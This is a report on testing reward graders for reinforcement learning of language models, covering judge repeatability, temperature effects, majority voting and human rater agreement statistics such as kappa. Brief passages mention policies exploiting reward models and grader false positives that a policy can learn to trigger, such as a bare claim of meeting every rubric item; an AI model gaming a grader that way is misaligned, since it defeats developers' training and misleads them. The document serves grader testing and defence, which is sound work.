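# Testing reward graders in reinforcement learning for reproducibility, rater agreement and edge cases

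## What is a reward grader, and what do the three tests check?

A reward grader is the program, model or person that scores an AI model's output during reinforcement learning. The model tries a task many times, the grader scores each attempt, and an algorithm adjusts the model to make attempts like the high-scoring ones more likely. AI companies use reinforcement learning to improve large language models (LLMs, the systems behind chatbots) at mathematics and programming, and increasingly at tasks with no answer key, such as giving medical advice.

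The score is the algorithm's only information about how good an output is. If a grader gives bad answers high scores, training produces more of them, and the average score still rises. Developers therefore have reason to test the grader before training against it. They can check whether it gives the same output the same score twice, whether qualified people agree on the labels it should match, and whether it correctly scores kinds of output that nobody labelled.

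### The training loop

Researchers call the model in training the *policy* and each of its attempts a *rollout*. Barber and Denain, writing for the research organisation Epoch AI, describe a task as a prompt and a grader that determines whether, or how far, the policy met the objective. The objective might be to fix a bug in a code repository or find the cheapest two-bedroom listing on a copy of a rental website.

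The Chinese company DeepSeek described one training run in detail in *DeepSeek-R1* (2025). At each step, the policy received 32 questions and produced 16 rollouts for each, the grader scored all 512 rollouts, and the algorithm updated the policy. The run lasted 10,400 steps, so the grader gave about 5.3 million grades, far more than anyone would read. Over the run, the policy's accuracy on the 2024 AIME, an American mathematics competition, rose from 15.6% to 77.9%.

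The algorithm, Group Relative Policy Optimization or GRPO, comes from an earlier DeepSeek paper, *DeepSeekMath* (2024). It converts each reward into an *advantage* by comparing a rollout with the other rollouts of the same task. For a group of $G$ rollouts with rewards $r_1$ to $r_G$, the advantage of rollout $i$ is the reward minus the group's mean, divided by the group's standard deviation:

$$A_i = \frac{r_i - \operatorname{mean}(r_1,\dots,r_G)}{\operatorname{std}(r_1,\dots,r_G)}$$

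A positive advantage makes that rollout more likely in future, and a negative one makes it less likely. Adding the same amount to every reward in a group doesn't change the advantages, so a grader does no harm if it marks every rollout too low by the same amount, but it does if it marks only some of them too low.

The textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) points out that dividing by the standard deviation makes advantages larger when nearly all the rollouts in a group get the same grade. Suppose all 16 rollouts fail at a hard problem, but the grader wrongly passes one of them. That rollout gets an advantage of 3.9, whereas in a group where eight rollouts pass and eight fail, each passing rollout gets an advantage of 1. A single mistaken pass on a hard task can therefore have almost four times the weight of a correct pass on a task of medium difficulty.

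### Kinds of grader

An *answer checker* compares the policy's final answer with a reference. For mathematics questions, DeepSeek required the policy to put its answer in a fixed format, such as inside a box, so that a simple rule could find and check it. A *test suite* runs the policy's output and checks the result. For programming problems, DeepSeek compiled the policy's code and ran it on predefined test cases.

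A *reward model* is a neural network that developers train to predict a score, usually from examples of which of two answers someone preferred. DeepSeek trained one for helpfulness on 66,000 pairs of answers. Another model, DeepSeek-V3, supplied the preferences by judging each pair four times with the answers in random order. The developers averaged each answer's scores and kept only the pairs where the two averages differed by more than 1. They used no reward models for mathematics and code, because they had seen policies exploit such models in large-scale training.

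An *LLM judge* is a language model that a developer prompts to grade answers, often with a *rubric*, a list of written criteria. With a judge, developers can train models on questions that no simple rule can grade. In *Rubrics as Rewards*, Gunjal, Wang and colleagues (2025) compiled about 20,000 medical prompts, each with its own rubric, and trained a policy on them with OpenAI's GPT-4o-mini as the judge. The rubrics averaged 7.5 items.

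Many systems combine these kinds of grader. OpenAI's *Graders*, a guide to a feature the company is now withdrawing, includes a grader that checks for an exact match on an email address and a close match on a name, then averages the two results.

Even among graders of the same kind, the choice of grader changes the outcome. In *Judging the Judges*, Liu, Harrington and colleagues (2026) trained the same small policy on the same medical rubrics with five different judges. On HealthBench, a set of clinical conversations with rubrics written by physicians, the policy scored 0.257 before training and between 0.296 and 0.339 after, depending on the judge. An LLM judge also marked HealthBench, so part of the spread could come from the marking. But when they repeated the comparison with science rubrics and tested the policies on GPQA Diamond, a multiple-choice test with an answer key, the scores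 still ranged from 0.345 to 0.406.

### A medical question and five rubric items

One of the questions that Gunjal and colleagues publish is how much sodium bicarbonate a 65 kg man with dangerously acidic blood should get in the first four hours. The standard formula multiplies his base deficit (40) by his weight (65) and by 0.3, which gives 780 milliequivalents (mEq). The reference answer recommends only about 150 mEq at first, because overcorrection is risky.

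The table below adapts five of the seven items in the published rubric and applies them to four invented answers. An LLM judge marks each item yes or no. The reward is the total weight of the items an answer meets, divided by 20, the total weight of all five items. Later examples use the same grader.

| Rubric item | Weight | Answer A | Answer B | Answer C | Answer D |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Applies the bicarbonate formula | 5 | yes | yes | no | no |
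| 2. Recommends about 150 mEq over four hours | 5 | yes | no | yes | no |
| 3. Explains why the first dose is only partial | 4 | yes | no | yes | no |
| 4. Shows the arithmetic leading to 780 mEq | 3 | yes | yes | no | no |
| 5. Uses the patient's weight and blood values | 3 | yes | yes | no | no |
| **Reward** | | 1.00 | 0.55 | 0.45 | 0.00 |
| **Advantage** | | +1.41 | +0.14 | −0.14 | −1.41 |

Answer B does the calculation correctly but then recommends all 780 mEq. Answer C recommends and explains the safe dose but shows no working. Although every verdict in the table is right, training would still push the policy towards B and away from C.

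The published rubric also has an item, with a weight of 1, that penalises an answer for giving the full amount without mentioning the risk. *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) gives a formula that credits an answer for avoiding a negative item, and by that formula B would still score higher than C, 0.52 to 0.48. But when Gunjal and colleagues trained a policy on summed items, they replaced the published weights with a fixed scale: 1.0 for an essential item, 0.7 for an important one and 0.9 for a penalty. On that scale, C would score higher than B, 0.52 to 0.48. So a grader can judge every item correctly and still reward the worse answer, depending on the weights chosen.

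### How graders err

For a grader that only passes or fails outputs, a *false positive* is a wrong output that the grader accepts, and a *false negative* is a correct output that it rejects. The false-positive rate is the share of wrong outputs that it accepts, and the false-negative rate is the share of correct outputs that it rejects. Subtracting both rates from 1 gives J, a measure of how much signal the grades still carry. *Checking the Checkers* (Gupta and Joshi, 2026), a survey of 58 studies of grader errors, gives an example of a false negative in which a checker that compares strings may reject the policy's answer "0.5" because the key has "1/2". With a rubric, the same terms apply to each item, so crediting answer C with arithmetic it never showed would be a false positive on item 4.

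Both terms depend on what the developer counts as correct. Gupta and Joshi note that if the developer cares about valid reasoning, a right answer based on faulty steps is also a false positive.

It also matters whether the errors follow a pattern. In *Delay, Plateau, or Collapse*, Egashira, Vero and colleagues (2026) call an error *random* if its probability depends only on whether the output is correct, and *systematic* if it also depends on some other property of the task or output. For their experiments, they built graders that rejected correct answers in English, passed wrong answers close to the right number, or passed anything containing the word "python".

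A policy can learn to trigger or avoid systematic errors but not random ones. Random error rates therefore stay constant during training, while systematic error rates can change as the policy does. Gupta and Joshi call a systematic false positive *exploitable* when the policy can trigger it often enough for training to reinforce that behavior.

### Stable scores and right scores

A grader is *reliable* if it gives the same thing the same score each time, and *valid* if that score is right. *Reliability*, a textbook chapter from Stanford AIMS Lab, illustrates the difference with a thermometer that always reads two degrees too high. A grader that gives every output 7 out of 10 is perfectly repeatable but useless. Under GRPO, every reward equals the group's mean, so no rollout has an advantage and the policy learns nothing. A grader that scored answers by word count would be just as repeatable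 but would do more damage, because its scores would differ between rollouts and the policy would be trained on differences in length.

The chapter also defines reliability more strictly, in statistical terms, as the share of the variation in scores that comes from real differences between the things measured. The grader that always gives 7 out of 10 produces no variation, so its stability does not make it reliable by that definition. Agreement coefficients, which researchers use for human raters, have a comparable safeguard because they correct for agreement by chance.

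A judge with somewhat unstable verdicts may still be worth training against, although according to the same chapter, an instrument whose readings fluctuate at random cannot be accurate in any useful sense. That claim is probably too strong for training, since Gupta and Joshi conclude from their survey that random errors mostly slow learning down.

NIST (1994), the US standards institute, defines *repeatability* as how closely results agree when the same observer measures the same thing again within a short time, using the same procedure and instrument. It defines *reproducibility* as how closely results agree when conditions change, and a valid claim of reproducibility has to specify what changed. In this report, *reproducibility* covers both. It means that a grader gives the same output the same score on a second grading, whether nothing has changed or only something that should not matter,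 such as the order of the rubric items. *Repeatability* is the narrower case in which nothing has changed.

NIST also defines "random" and "systematic" error differently from Egashira and colleagues. For NIST, random error is whatever would average out over endless repeat measurements, and systematic error is whatever would remain. If a judge wrongly credits 30% of unmet items, whatever the answer looks like, answer C would average about 0.62 over many gradings instead of the 0.45 it deserves. That excess is systematic by NIST's definition, but Egashira and colleagues would call the judge's errors entirely random because no feature of an answer triggers them. Their definition is more useful for graders because it separates errors a policy can learn to trigger from those it cannot.

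### The three questions

Invisible Technologies, a vendor of training environments, lists three tests for a grader: whether it returns the same score on the same output, whether it is consistent across raters, and whether it works on edge cases that the original labels missed. OpenAI similarly advises developers in its guide to run several answers through an LLM judge to check that its grading is stable, and to add edge cases as they discover them. OpenAI treats the human expert's grade as the ground truth, though a second expert might have given a different one.

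*Does the grader give the same output the same score each time?* Regrading finds errors that vary from one grading to the next. For example, if the judge regrades answer C and now wrongly credits it with using the patient's values, C's reward rises from 0.45 to 0.60 and its advantage goes from −0.14 to +0.18, so training reinforces an answer that it would otherwise have discouraged. B's advantage falls from +0.14 to +0.04, although its own grade is unchanged. If the tester also changes something irrelevant between gradings, such as the order of the items, the test can expose a systematic error tied to that change. It cannot find an error that recurs every time, such as a string-matching checker always rejecting "0.5".

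*Do qualified raters agree on the labels?* To count a grader's false positives and false negatives, a developer needs reference labels, which are human judgements or trusted answers to check the grader against. Two doctors might well disagree about whether the remark "bicarbonate should be given cautiously" satisfies item 3, which asks for an explanation. If they do, the rubric item is ambiguous or one doctor's label is wrong, and a judge that matches either doctor has made no clear error. Where the doctors agree, the developer can estimate both error rates by comparing the judge's grades with their labels. This estimate includes errors the judge makes consistently, which regrading misses, but it holds only for the kinds of answer the doctors saw.

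*Does the grader still score correctly on edge cases?* An edge case is a kind of output that is rare or absent in the reference labels. For the bicarbonate question, it could be a correct answer in Spanish, a dose in grams, or a text consisting only of the claim that it meets all five items. Testers look for systematic errors on these cases, especially exploitable false positives, because a policy that produces millions of rollouts will eventually produce outputs that no doctor labelled. A judge that matches the doctors on every ordinary answer might still give the bare claim the full 20 points on every regrading.

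## Does the grader give the same output the same score again?

The simplest test of a grader is to run it again on an output it has already scored. An answer checker that compares strings will give the same score, because it applies the same rule to the same text. A test suite usually will too, unless its tests depend on something like timing or a network connection. A reward model computes a number directly, without writing any text, so its score barely changes. An LLM judge is more likely to fail, because it writes its verdict token by token and can write a different one next time.

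### Measuring repeatability

A tester grades one item $N$ times and counts the verdicts. The *flip rate* is the share of gradings that differ from the most common verdict:

$$\text{flip rate} = 1 - \frac{\text{count of the most common verdict}}{N}$$

Suppose a judge grades answer C from the bicarbonate example ten times. It gives the same verdict every time on four rubric items, but on item 3, on why the first dose is only partial, it says "yes" seven times and "no" three times. Item 3 has a flip rate of 30%, and the mean over the five items is 6%. Each "no" on item 3 cuts C's reward from 0.45 to 0.25 and its advantage from −0.14 to −0.54.

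Reporting both the share of items that ever change (20% here) and the flip rate among those items (30%) helps show whether a few items flip often or many flip rarely. The mean flip rate is the product of the two, so it can't show this alone. If all five items had flipped 6% of the time, the mean would be the same, but a few extra gradings would settle almost every item. Extra gradings help much less for an item that splits 60/40.

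Some researchers instead report the share of pairs of gradings that disagree, called *pair disagreement* here. Ten gradings form 45 pairs, and a seven-to-three split makes 21 of them disagree, or 47%. Researchers often call this a flip rate too, although when flips are rare it is nearly twice the flip rate defined above. The share of items whose score ever changes also depends on how many times the tester grades each item, because added gradings can raise it but never lower it.

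### How often judges change their verdicts

*The Coin Flip Judge?* (Yagubyan, 2026) tested two judges, GPT-4o-mini and GPT-4.1-mini, on 29 tasks in ten categories, including writing, coding and mathematics. The judges compared the same two answers to each task 50 times, one from GPT-4o-mini and one from GPT-4o, and each time picked the better answer or declared a tie. The mean flip rate was 13.6%, or about one grading in seven.

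Few tasks were close to that mean. The median flip rate was 4% for one judge and 6% for the other, and each judge gave the same verdict every time on more than a quarter of the tasks. On another eight of the 29 tasks, each judge's flip rate was above 20%. The highest was 56%, and a rate above 50% was possible only because the judges could also call a tie.

Two features of the design probably raise these figures. Yagubyan chose pairs of answers that were similar in quality, and the judges scored both sets above 9 out of 10 on average. The experiment also shuffled the order of the two answers between trials, so a judge that favours whichever answer comes first could produce flips even if it always gave the same verdict on the same input.

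Numerical scores also varied when the same judges scored each answer alone from 1 to 10. Repeated scores for one answer had a standard deviation of about 0.6, so if two answers are scored once each and get an 8 and a 9, that is weak evidence that the second is better.

Ayyagari (2026), in *Pinned and Still Unstable*, tested whether judges still change their verdicts after the usual precautions of fixing the model version and setting the temperature, which controls randomness, to zero. Four judges compared answers from ten models with a fixed reference answer, always in the same order. The prompts came from two public benchmarks, Arena-Hard and AlpacaEval 2. Each judge graded every comparison ten times, except Claude Sonnet 4.6, which did not finish AlpacaEval 2.

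| Judge | Pair disagreement, Arena-Hard | Pair disagreement, AlpacaEval 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 0.13% | 0.24% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 3.57% | – |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 4.94% | 5.29% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 5.16% | 9.71% |

On Arena-Hard, 12.5% of Gemini's comparisons were unstable, meaning the verdict changed at least once in ten gradings. Pair disagreement among those comparisons was 39.6%, which corresponds to an overall flip rate of roughly 3.4%. The judges differed mainly in how many of their comparisons were unstable. Among unstable comparisons, pair disagreement was between 34% and 40% for every judge. Only 26% of Gemini's unstable comparisons had a single dissenting verdict, and half were split seven to three or closer.

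Haiku's near-perfect record may be partly due to stored responses, because Ayyagari did not prevent the cloud platform from returning them for repeated requests. Stored responses would make any judge look more consistent, and the platform may have returned them more often for some judges than for others. Gemini also ran with the smallest reasoning budget the platform allows, which could have made its scores more or less stable.

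Anyone repeating such a test should also check that their software can read every verdict. In a pilot, Ayyagari's software failed to extract about 24% of Gemini's verdicts, mainly because the judge reached the length limit before giving one. Requiring the judge to fill in fixed fields removed nearly all of these failures. A small number of gradings can also miss a common verdict. Ayyagari calculates that a verdict that never appears in five gradings could still be the one the judge gives as much as about 45% of the time.

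These flips had little effect on Gemini's ranking of the ten models, because each model's score averages hundreds of verdicts. The top five models were the same in all ten runs. Flips matter more in GRPO, where a single changed verdict can alter every advantage in a group.

Open-weight judges, which anyone can download and run, have done no better. In *Rating Roulette*, Haldar and Hockenmaier (2025) ran three of them three times each with sampling on. They measured repeatability with Krippendorff's alpha, which is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for the agreement expected by chance. When the judges decided whether a summary was consistent with its source article, alpha was 0.33 for Llama 3.1, 0.63 for a version of DeepSeek-R1 and 0.79 for Qwen 3. When they picked the better of two conversations from the MT-Bench benchmark, alpha fell to 0.27, 0.51 and 0.56 respectively. Even Qwen 3 gave the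 same verdict in all three runs on only 61.3% of the conversations, which implies a flip rate of at least 12.9%, close to Yagubyan's figure.

### Does temperature zero make a judge repeatable?

A language model writes one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. At each step it computes a probability for every possible next token, and the software picks one. At a temperature of 1, the software draws at random according to those probabilities. Lower temperatures favour the more likely tokens, and at zero the software should always pick the most likely one. Developers therefore often assume that a judge at temperature zero will produce exactly the same output whenever it gets the same input.

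Lowering the temperature makes a judge's scores much more consistent. In *Detecting and Controlling Sycophancy with Cascading Linear Features* (2026), a judge scored 30 responses five times each at three temperatures. The average standard deviation of its scores for one response was 1.01 at temperature 1, 0.59 at 0.5, and 0.07 at zero. In Yagubyan's experiment, setting the temperature to zero cut the mean flip rate from 13.3% to 2.8% for GPT-4o-mini, and from 13.9% to 7.9% for GPT-4.1-mini.

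Yagubyan attributes the remaining flips to the provider's computing system. Answer order is another possible cause if the shuffling continued at temperature zero. GPT-4.1-mini flipped half the time on one task, as would a judge that always chose the first answer if the order were random. Ayyagari's results are better evidence that temperature zero is not enough to make scores repeatable, because the answer order never changed in those tests.

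*Necessary but Not Sufficient* (Tamba, 2026) examined a safety-testing tool from Japan's AI Safety Institute and found that it called its judge without setting a temperature, so the provider applied its default of 1.0 without notice. Over 20 identical runs, some borderline items had disagreement rates of up to about 50%. Tamba then ran 690 gradings under several settings. At temperature zero, verdicts flipped less often but still flipped. One or two of the seven borderline items still changed when Tamba limited sampling to the most likely token. Anthropic has dropped the temperature setting for Claude Opus 4.7 and 4.8.

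If only one token is eligible, random sampling can't change the verdict, so the probabilities must differ between runs. Ayyagari lists three likely reasons. One is floating-point arithmetic, in which a computer keeps a limited number of digits, so the result of a sum can depend on the order of the additions. With three digits, adding 4 to 1,000 gives 1,000 after rounding, and adding another 4 gives 1,000 again. Adding the two 4s first gives 8, and adding that to 1,000 gives 1,010 after rounding. Providers process many customers' requests together in a batch, and the size of the batch can change the order in which the chip adds numbers.

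Routing may also change the score. In a mixture-of-experts model, each token passes through only a few of the model's subnetworks, and which ones can depend on the other requests in the batch. Providers also spread requests across different generations of hardware, which may round differently.

Such differences are tiny and usually have no effect. They matter when two tokens are almost equally likely, because they can then change which one the judge picks, and everything it writes afterwards builds on that token. This can happen at many points when a judge writes out its reasoning before the verdict. *Safer or Luckier?* (2025), a study of LLM judges of safety, also found changed votes at temperature zero but draws a milder conclusion. It argues that if such a small disturbance can change the vote, the judge must have rated the two answers almost equally, and that they may really be equally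 safe.

The evidence is stronger for some of these causes than for others. Sampling is an established cause, since changing the temperature alone changes how much the verdicts vary. Tamba's experiment also establishes that it isn't the only one. Earlier work had documented that batching, routing and hardware differences cause variation in language models generally, but Ayyagari could not tell which of them changed the judges' verdicts, because a customer of a cloud service sees only the output.

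An experiment on private hardware fits the idea that shared servers are responsible. Schroeder and Wood-Doughty (2024), in *Can You Trust LLM Judgments?*, ran three small judges on their own two graphics cards. Each judge chose the best of five answers to a question, and repeated the choice 100 times. At temperature zero, the judges were perfectly repeatable. But the models and tasks differed from Ayyagari's, so the comparison doesn't prove that the servers caused the difference in repeatability.

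Schroeder and Wood-Doughty measured repeatability with McDonald's omega, a coefficient from psychological testing. If the errors of separate gradings are unrelated, it is

$$\omega = \frac{\left(\sum_i \lambda_i\right)^2}{\left(\sum_i \lambda_i\right)^2 + \sum_i \theta_i}$$

where $\lambda_i$ is how strongly grading $i$ reflects the judge's underlying verdict and $\theta_i$ is the variance of its error. Omega was exactly 1 at temperature zero and between 0.42 and 0.80 at higher temperatures. By a common rule of thumb, values below 0.7 are questionable.

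The lower values are hard to interpret, however. Under this formula, omega describes the total of all 100 gradings and rises with the number of gradings. An omega of 0.6 for 100 equally good gradings would mean that a single grading has a reliability of about 0.015, which is implausibly low. More likely, the formula fits badly because it was designed for numerical scores, and the grader chooses between five letters. The flip rate avoids this problem because it only counts verdicts.

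Even a perfectly repeatable judge may be repeating a poor verdict. Schroeder and Wood-Doughty call this "fixed randomness": temperature zero picks one of the verdicts the judge could have given and returns it every time. Haldar and Hockenmaier compared the options on the summary task, using the judges' accuracy against human labels, averaged over consistent and inconsistent summaries:

| Judge | One run with sampling (mean ± standard deviation) | Majority of three runs | Sampling off |
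|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 | 59.1 ± 2.06 | 61.4 | 58.4 |
| DeepSeek-R1 (distilled) | 69.8 ± 0.50 | 72.3 | 69.3 |
| Qwen 3 | 79.4 ± 0.32 | 80.6 | 79.2 |

They conclude that switching sampling off makes judges less accurate, but the loss compared with an average single run is at most 0.7 points, no larger than the ordinary variation between runs. A majority vote gives a clearer gain of 1.4 to 3.0 points over the judge with sampling off. So a developer who can grade each output several times may do better to leave sampling on and take the majority verdict.

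### Yes/no rubric items are steadier

Judges can be much more repeatable when they grade one rubric item at a time. In *Step-wise Rubric Rewards for LLM Reasoning*, Xie, Zhao and colleagues (2026) trained models on mathematics problems with GPT-OSS-20B as the judge. For each rubric item, the judge decided whether the solution met it and which step the item concerned. When the judge graded ten fixed solutions ten times each, its repeated verdicts agreed 98.3% of the time and its repeated choices of step 99.7% of the time.

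The three small judges that Schroeder and Wood-Doughty tested also improved when their task was easier. Omega rose to about 0.99 when the judges were given the right answer and only had to mark a response correct or incorrect.

The task explains much of this. One item that Xie and colleagues publish asks whether a solution multiplies two given equations to get 12, which a judge can settle by finding the line in the text. A judge choosing the better of two good essays can't settle the question that way. Some developers write their criteria to make such direct checks possible. *Continual Learning Exam* (2026), a benchmark with 16,125 rubric criteria, required task authors to specify one unambiguous expected outcome for each criterion and the evidence needed to verify it.

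The measured agreement also depends on which items are regraded. If the solutions that Xie and colleagues regraded were typical, they contained only about 66 rubric items in all. Agreement would be lower if more of those items had been borderline. Yagubyan deliberately used tasks that were close calls, yet the steadier half of them had a mean flip rate of only 2.9%.

How large the gap looks also depends on the measure. The table below puts several results on roughly the same scale, the share of repeated gradings that agree. The figures for Yagubyan and for Haldar and Hockenmaier are converted from the numbers they report.

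| Source | Judge | Task | Repeated verdicts that agree |
|---|---|---|---|
| Haldar and Hockenmaier | Qwen 3 | Choose the better conversation, sampling on | at most 74% |
| Yagubyan | GPT-4o-mini and GPT-4.1-mini | Choose the better of two similar answers, temperature 1 | about 80% |
| Ayyagari | Gemini 2.5 Pro | Compare an answer with a reference, temperature 0 | 95.1% |
| Xie and colleagues | GPT-OSS-20B | Decide whether a solution meets a rubric item | 98.3% |
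| Ayyagari | Claude Haiku 4.5 | Compare an answer with a reference, temperature 0 | 99.9% |

None of these percentages corrects for chance. A judge that said yes at random 90% of the time would agree with itself on 82% of items, so a high figure means less when nearly every item gets the same verdict.

An answer's total reward is less repeatable than the verdicts on individual items, because a change in any verdict can change the total. If each item's verdict differs between two gradings 1.7% of the time, and the items vary independently, two gradings of an answer on the five-item bicarbonate rubric will differ on at least one item about 8% of the time. Most of the resulting changes in reward will be small.

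### Changes that should not matter

A grader can also change its score when the tester changes something irrelevant to the output's quality. The tester has to decide what counts as irrelevant. If a rubric rewards brevity, for instance, a longer paraphrase should get a lower score.

*Model version.* The most careful evidence comes from student essays. Sunkavalli (2026), in *LLM Judges as Raters*, had 12 judges score 2,377 essays in Portuguese and English, after fixing the hypotheses and rules of analysis in advance. Each judge scored each essay at least three times at a temperature of 0.7. On the 977 Portuguese essays, which have scores from 0 to 1,000, all five changes of model version shifted the average score by more than chance could explain:

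| Change of version | Shift in average score |
|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 to 4.5 | +45 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 to 4.6 | −133 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 to 4.6 | −19 |
| Amazon Nova Lite to Nova 2 Lite | +125 |
| Llama 3.3 to Llama 4 | −71 |

By comparison, when one version scored the same essay again, its scores typically varied by about 43 points. The sampling temperature accounted for 38% to 100% of that variation, depending on the judge. A developer can therefore remove much of it by lowering the temperature, but this doesn't remove the effect of a version change, which applies to every essay.

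How much a shift harms training depends on how the developer uses the score. Under GRPO, a shift that lowers every rollout's score in a group equally does no harm, but if the provider switched versions halfway through a group, only some of the scores would drop. The shift also matters if the developer turns the score into a pass or fail. With a pass mark of 600, 56% of all the essays in the audit passed under the human reference scores but failed under Nova Lite, one of the harshest judges.

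Sunkavalli suggests keeping a fixed set of essays and scoring them again whenever the grader's version might have changed. With 20 essays, this check would detect four of the five shifts at least 86% of the time, but detecting the smallest would take about 100 essays. Developers also can't count on an old version staying available. Sunkavalli lost access to Claude Sonnet 4 partway through the study, when the provider retired it to legacy status.

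*Prompt wording.* Yagubyan reworded the judges' instructions without changing their meaning and had both judges grade ten of the tasks 20 times with each version. The majority verdict changed in five of the 20 combinations of judge and task. Some of those changes are probably due to chance, because the majority can easily change when a task's 20 gradings split almost evenly.

Sunkavalli paraphrased the essay rubrics and checked whether the judges kept the same order from harshest to most lenient. Kendall's tau, which is 1 if two orders are identical and about 0 if they are unrelated, was 0.89 in Portuguese but only 0.56 in English. So in English, which judge looked harsh depended partly on the rubric's wording.

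When a judge compares two answers, swapping their order should not change which one wins. Yagubyan reports that GPT-4o-mini favoured answer A in 21 of 29 tasks, which is unlikely to be chance, and GPT-4.1-mini did so in 17, which could be. But the paper uses "A" both for the answer shown first and for the answer written by GPT-4o-mini, so GPT-4o-mini might have been favouring its own answers rather than the ones shown first.

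In a pilot with 80 prompts, Ayyagari swapped the order of the answers from two Gemini models. The same model won overall in every run whichever answer came first, and Claude Haiku's pair disagreement only went from 2.86% to 2.89%. But one of the models was clearly stronger, and order is more likely to matter when two answers are close in quality. A nearly equal rate of disagreement also doesn't show that each verdict stayed the same after the swap.

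Lower temperatures may not help with this kind of inconsistency. *Are We on the Right Way to Assessing LLM-as-a-Judge?* (2025) scores how unstable a judge's preferences are within a pair of answers. A small Qwen 3 judge scored 0.379 on the harder set of questions at temperatures of both 0.1 and 0.9.

*Paraphrased or reformatted outputs.* *reWordBench* (Wu and colleagues, 2025) alters the inputs of an existing reward model test in ways that preserve their meaning or the correct ranking of the answers. Even minor changes made leading reward models much less accurate, and some fell below chance. So a reward model that always gives identical text the same score can still change its ranking when someone rewrites the text. Wu and colleagues trained a reward model to give paraphrases similar scores, which made it more robust to paraphrasing and to other kinds of change.

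The *Judge Reliability Harness* (2026), an open-source tool, generates similar tests for LLM judges. None of the four judges its developers tested was reliable on all four benchmarks. Changes to formatting, wording and length caused inconsistent verdicts.

### What more gradings can fix

If a judge's verdicts vary, the obvious remedy is to grade each output several times and take the majority. Suppose the judge gives its usual verdict with probability $p$, and there are only two possible verdicts. The majority of three independent gradings matches the usual verdict with probability

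$$p^3 + 3p^2(1-p) = p^2(3-2p)$$

Yagubyan's mean flip rate of 13.6% gives a $p$ of 0.864, so three votes should raise the match rate from 86% to about 95%. But when Yagubyan drew smaller samples from the 50 recorded verdicts on each task, the match rate was only about 90% with three votes, and reaching 95% took 11.

The formula's estimate is too high because it assumes every task has the average flip rate. Yagubyan's 14 steadier tasks had a mean flip rate of 2.9%, and the other 15 had a mean of 23.6%. Three votes would bring the first group to 99.8% and the second to 86%, for an average of 93%. Differences within the second group lower the figure further.

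An item that splits 60/40 shows the difficulty:

| Number of votes | Match with the usual verdict, 86/14 split | Match with the usual verdict, 60/40 split |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 86% | 60% |
| 3 | 95% | 65% |
| 11 | over 99% | 75% |

Reaching 95% on the 60/40 item would take about 65 votes. Yagubyan's results have the same pattern. On the 15 less stable tasks, a 90% match took 15 votes, and even 50 votes did not guarantee 95% on the hardest.

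Voting is also expensive at training scale. Three votes per rollout would have raised the number of grades in the DeepSeek run from 5.3 million to about 16 million. It would be cheaper to grade each output a few times and add more votes only where those grades disagree. If the votes on an item are still split after many grades, rewriting the criterion may be a better use of money than more grading.

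Averaging numerical scores has a different limit. If a judge's scores for an essay are off by $b$ points on average and vary around that average with variance $\sigma^2$, the expected squared error of the mean of $k$ gradings is

$$b^2 + \frac{\sigma^2}{k}$$

Averaging more gradings reduces the variation between them but leaves the grader's average bias unchanged. In Sunkavalli's audit, Claude Sonnet 4.6 scored the Portuguese essays an average of 189 points below the human reference. With the typical variation of 43 points between gradings, a single grading would be off by about 194 points, the mean of three by about 191, and the mean of a thousand by 189. Subtracting an offset estimated from 100 human-scored essays helped more, reducing the typical error across all the judges from 191 points to 160. The rest of the error remained because the judges also disagreed with the human scores about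 which essays were better.

Voting and averaging can produce different rewards from the same verdicts. If a judge wrongly credits 30% of unmet rubric items, averaging gives answer C a reward of about 0.62, when it deserves 0.45. Taking the majority of 11 votes on each item reduces the chance of a wrong credit from 30% to about 8%, and C's expected reward falls to 0.49.

Taking a majority vote works only because the judge is right more often than it is wrong. If it wrongly credited C's missing arithmetic in 60% of gradings, a majority of 11 would be wrong 75% of the time. The developer can't tell from the verdicts alone whether the 60% are right or wrong, so they need a trustworthy human label.

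## How is agreement between human raters measured, and how high is it?

One expert's label is reliable only if other qualified people would have given the same one. A developer can check this by having two or more raters label the same outputs independently, then measuring how often their labels match. The choice of statistic matters because, on some statistics, two groups of raters whose labels match equally often can get very different scores.

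### Percent agreement and Cohen's kappa

*Percent agreement* is the share of outputs to which two raters give the same label. It is easy to understand, but some of the matches may occur by chance.

The psychologist Jacob Cohen proposed a correction in *A Coefficient of Agreement for Nominal Scales* (1960). Cohen's kappa is

$$\kappa = \frac{p_o - p_e}{1 - p_e}$$

where $p_o$ is the agreement the raters reached and $p_e$ is the agreement they would reach by chance, given how often each of them uses each label. For pass/fail labels from raters who pass shares $a$ and $b$ of the answers, $p_e = ab + (1-a)(1-b)$. Kappa is 1 for perfect agreement, 0 for agreement no better than chance, and negative for anything worse.

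In the table below, two raters label 100 answers from a strong policy, most of which pass, and 100 from a weaker policy, about half of which pass.

| | Strong policy | Weaker policy |
|---|---|---|
| Both raters pass | 85 | 45 |
| Both raters fail | 5 | 45 |
| Only the first rater passes | 5 | 5 |
| Only the second rater passes | 5 | 5 |
| Percent agreement | 90% | 90% |
| Agreement expected by chance | 82% | 50% |
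| **Kappa** | **0.44** | **0.80** |

For the strong policy, chance alone would produce 82 matches out of a possible 100, so the raters could exceed chance by at most 18 matches, and they exceeded it by 8. For the weaker policy, chance would produce 50 matches, and the raters exceeded that by 40 out of a possible 50.

Each rater failed ten of the strong policy's answers, but they agreed on only five of those. The lower kappa therefore reflects a real problem as well as the mix of answers, which critics of kappa say raters shouldn't be penalized for. If a judge copied the first rater's labels exactly and a developer tested it against the second rater's, it would have a false-positive rate of 50%, a false-negative rate of 5.6% and a J of 0.44. On the weaker policy's answers, both error rates would be 10% and J would be 0.80. J equals kappa whenever the two sets of labels have the same pass rate,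 so kappa gives a developer some idea of what J to expect from a grader as skilled as a human rater.

Some researchers also report a prevalence-adjusted kappa, or PABAK, which fixes chance agreement at 50% for pass/fail labels:

$$\text{PABAK} = 2p_o - 1$$

Prevalence-adjusted bias-adjusted kappa (PABAK) is 0.80 for both policies. It makes sets of answers with different pass rates easier to compare, but it only rescales percent agreement, so it can't show that the raters disagree about which answers fail.

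The same effect appears in real labels. In *Evaluating Large Language Model Raters for German Open-Response Clinical Questions*, Philipp, Fassbender and colleagues (2026) had ten physicians mark answers from five language models as correct or incorrect. Pairs of physicians agreed on 89.1% of the answers from Gemma 3 4B, a small model that was usually wrong, and on 82.9% of those from the larger Gemma 3 27B. But kappa was lower for the small model (0.62) than for the larger one (0.66).

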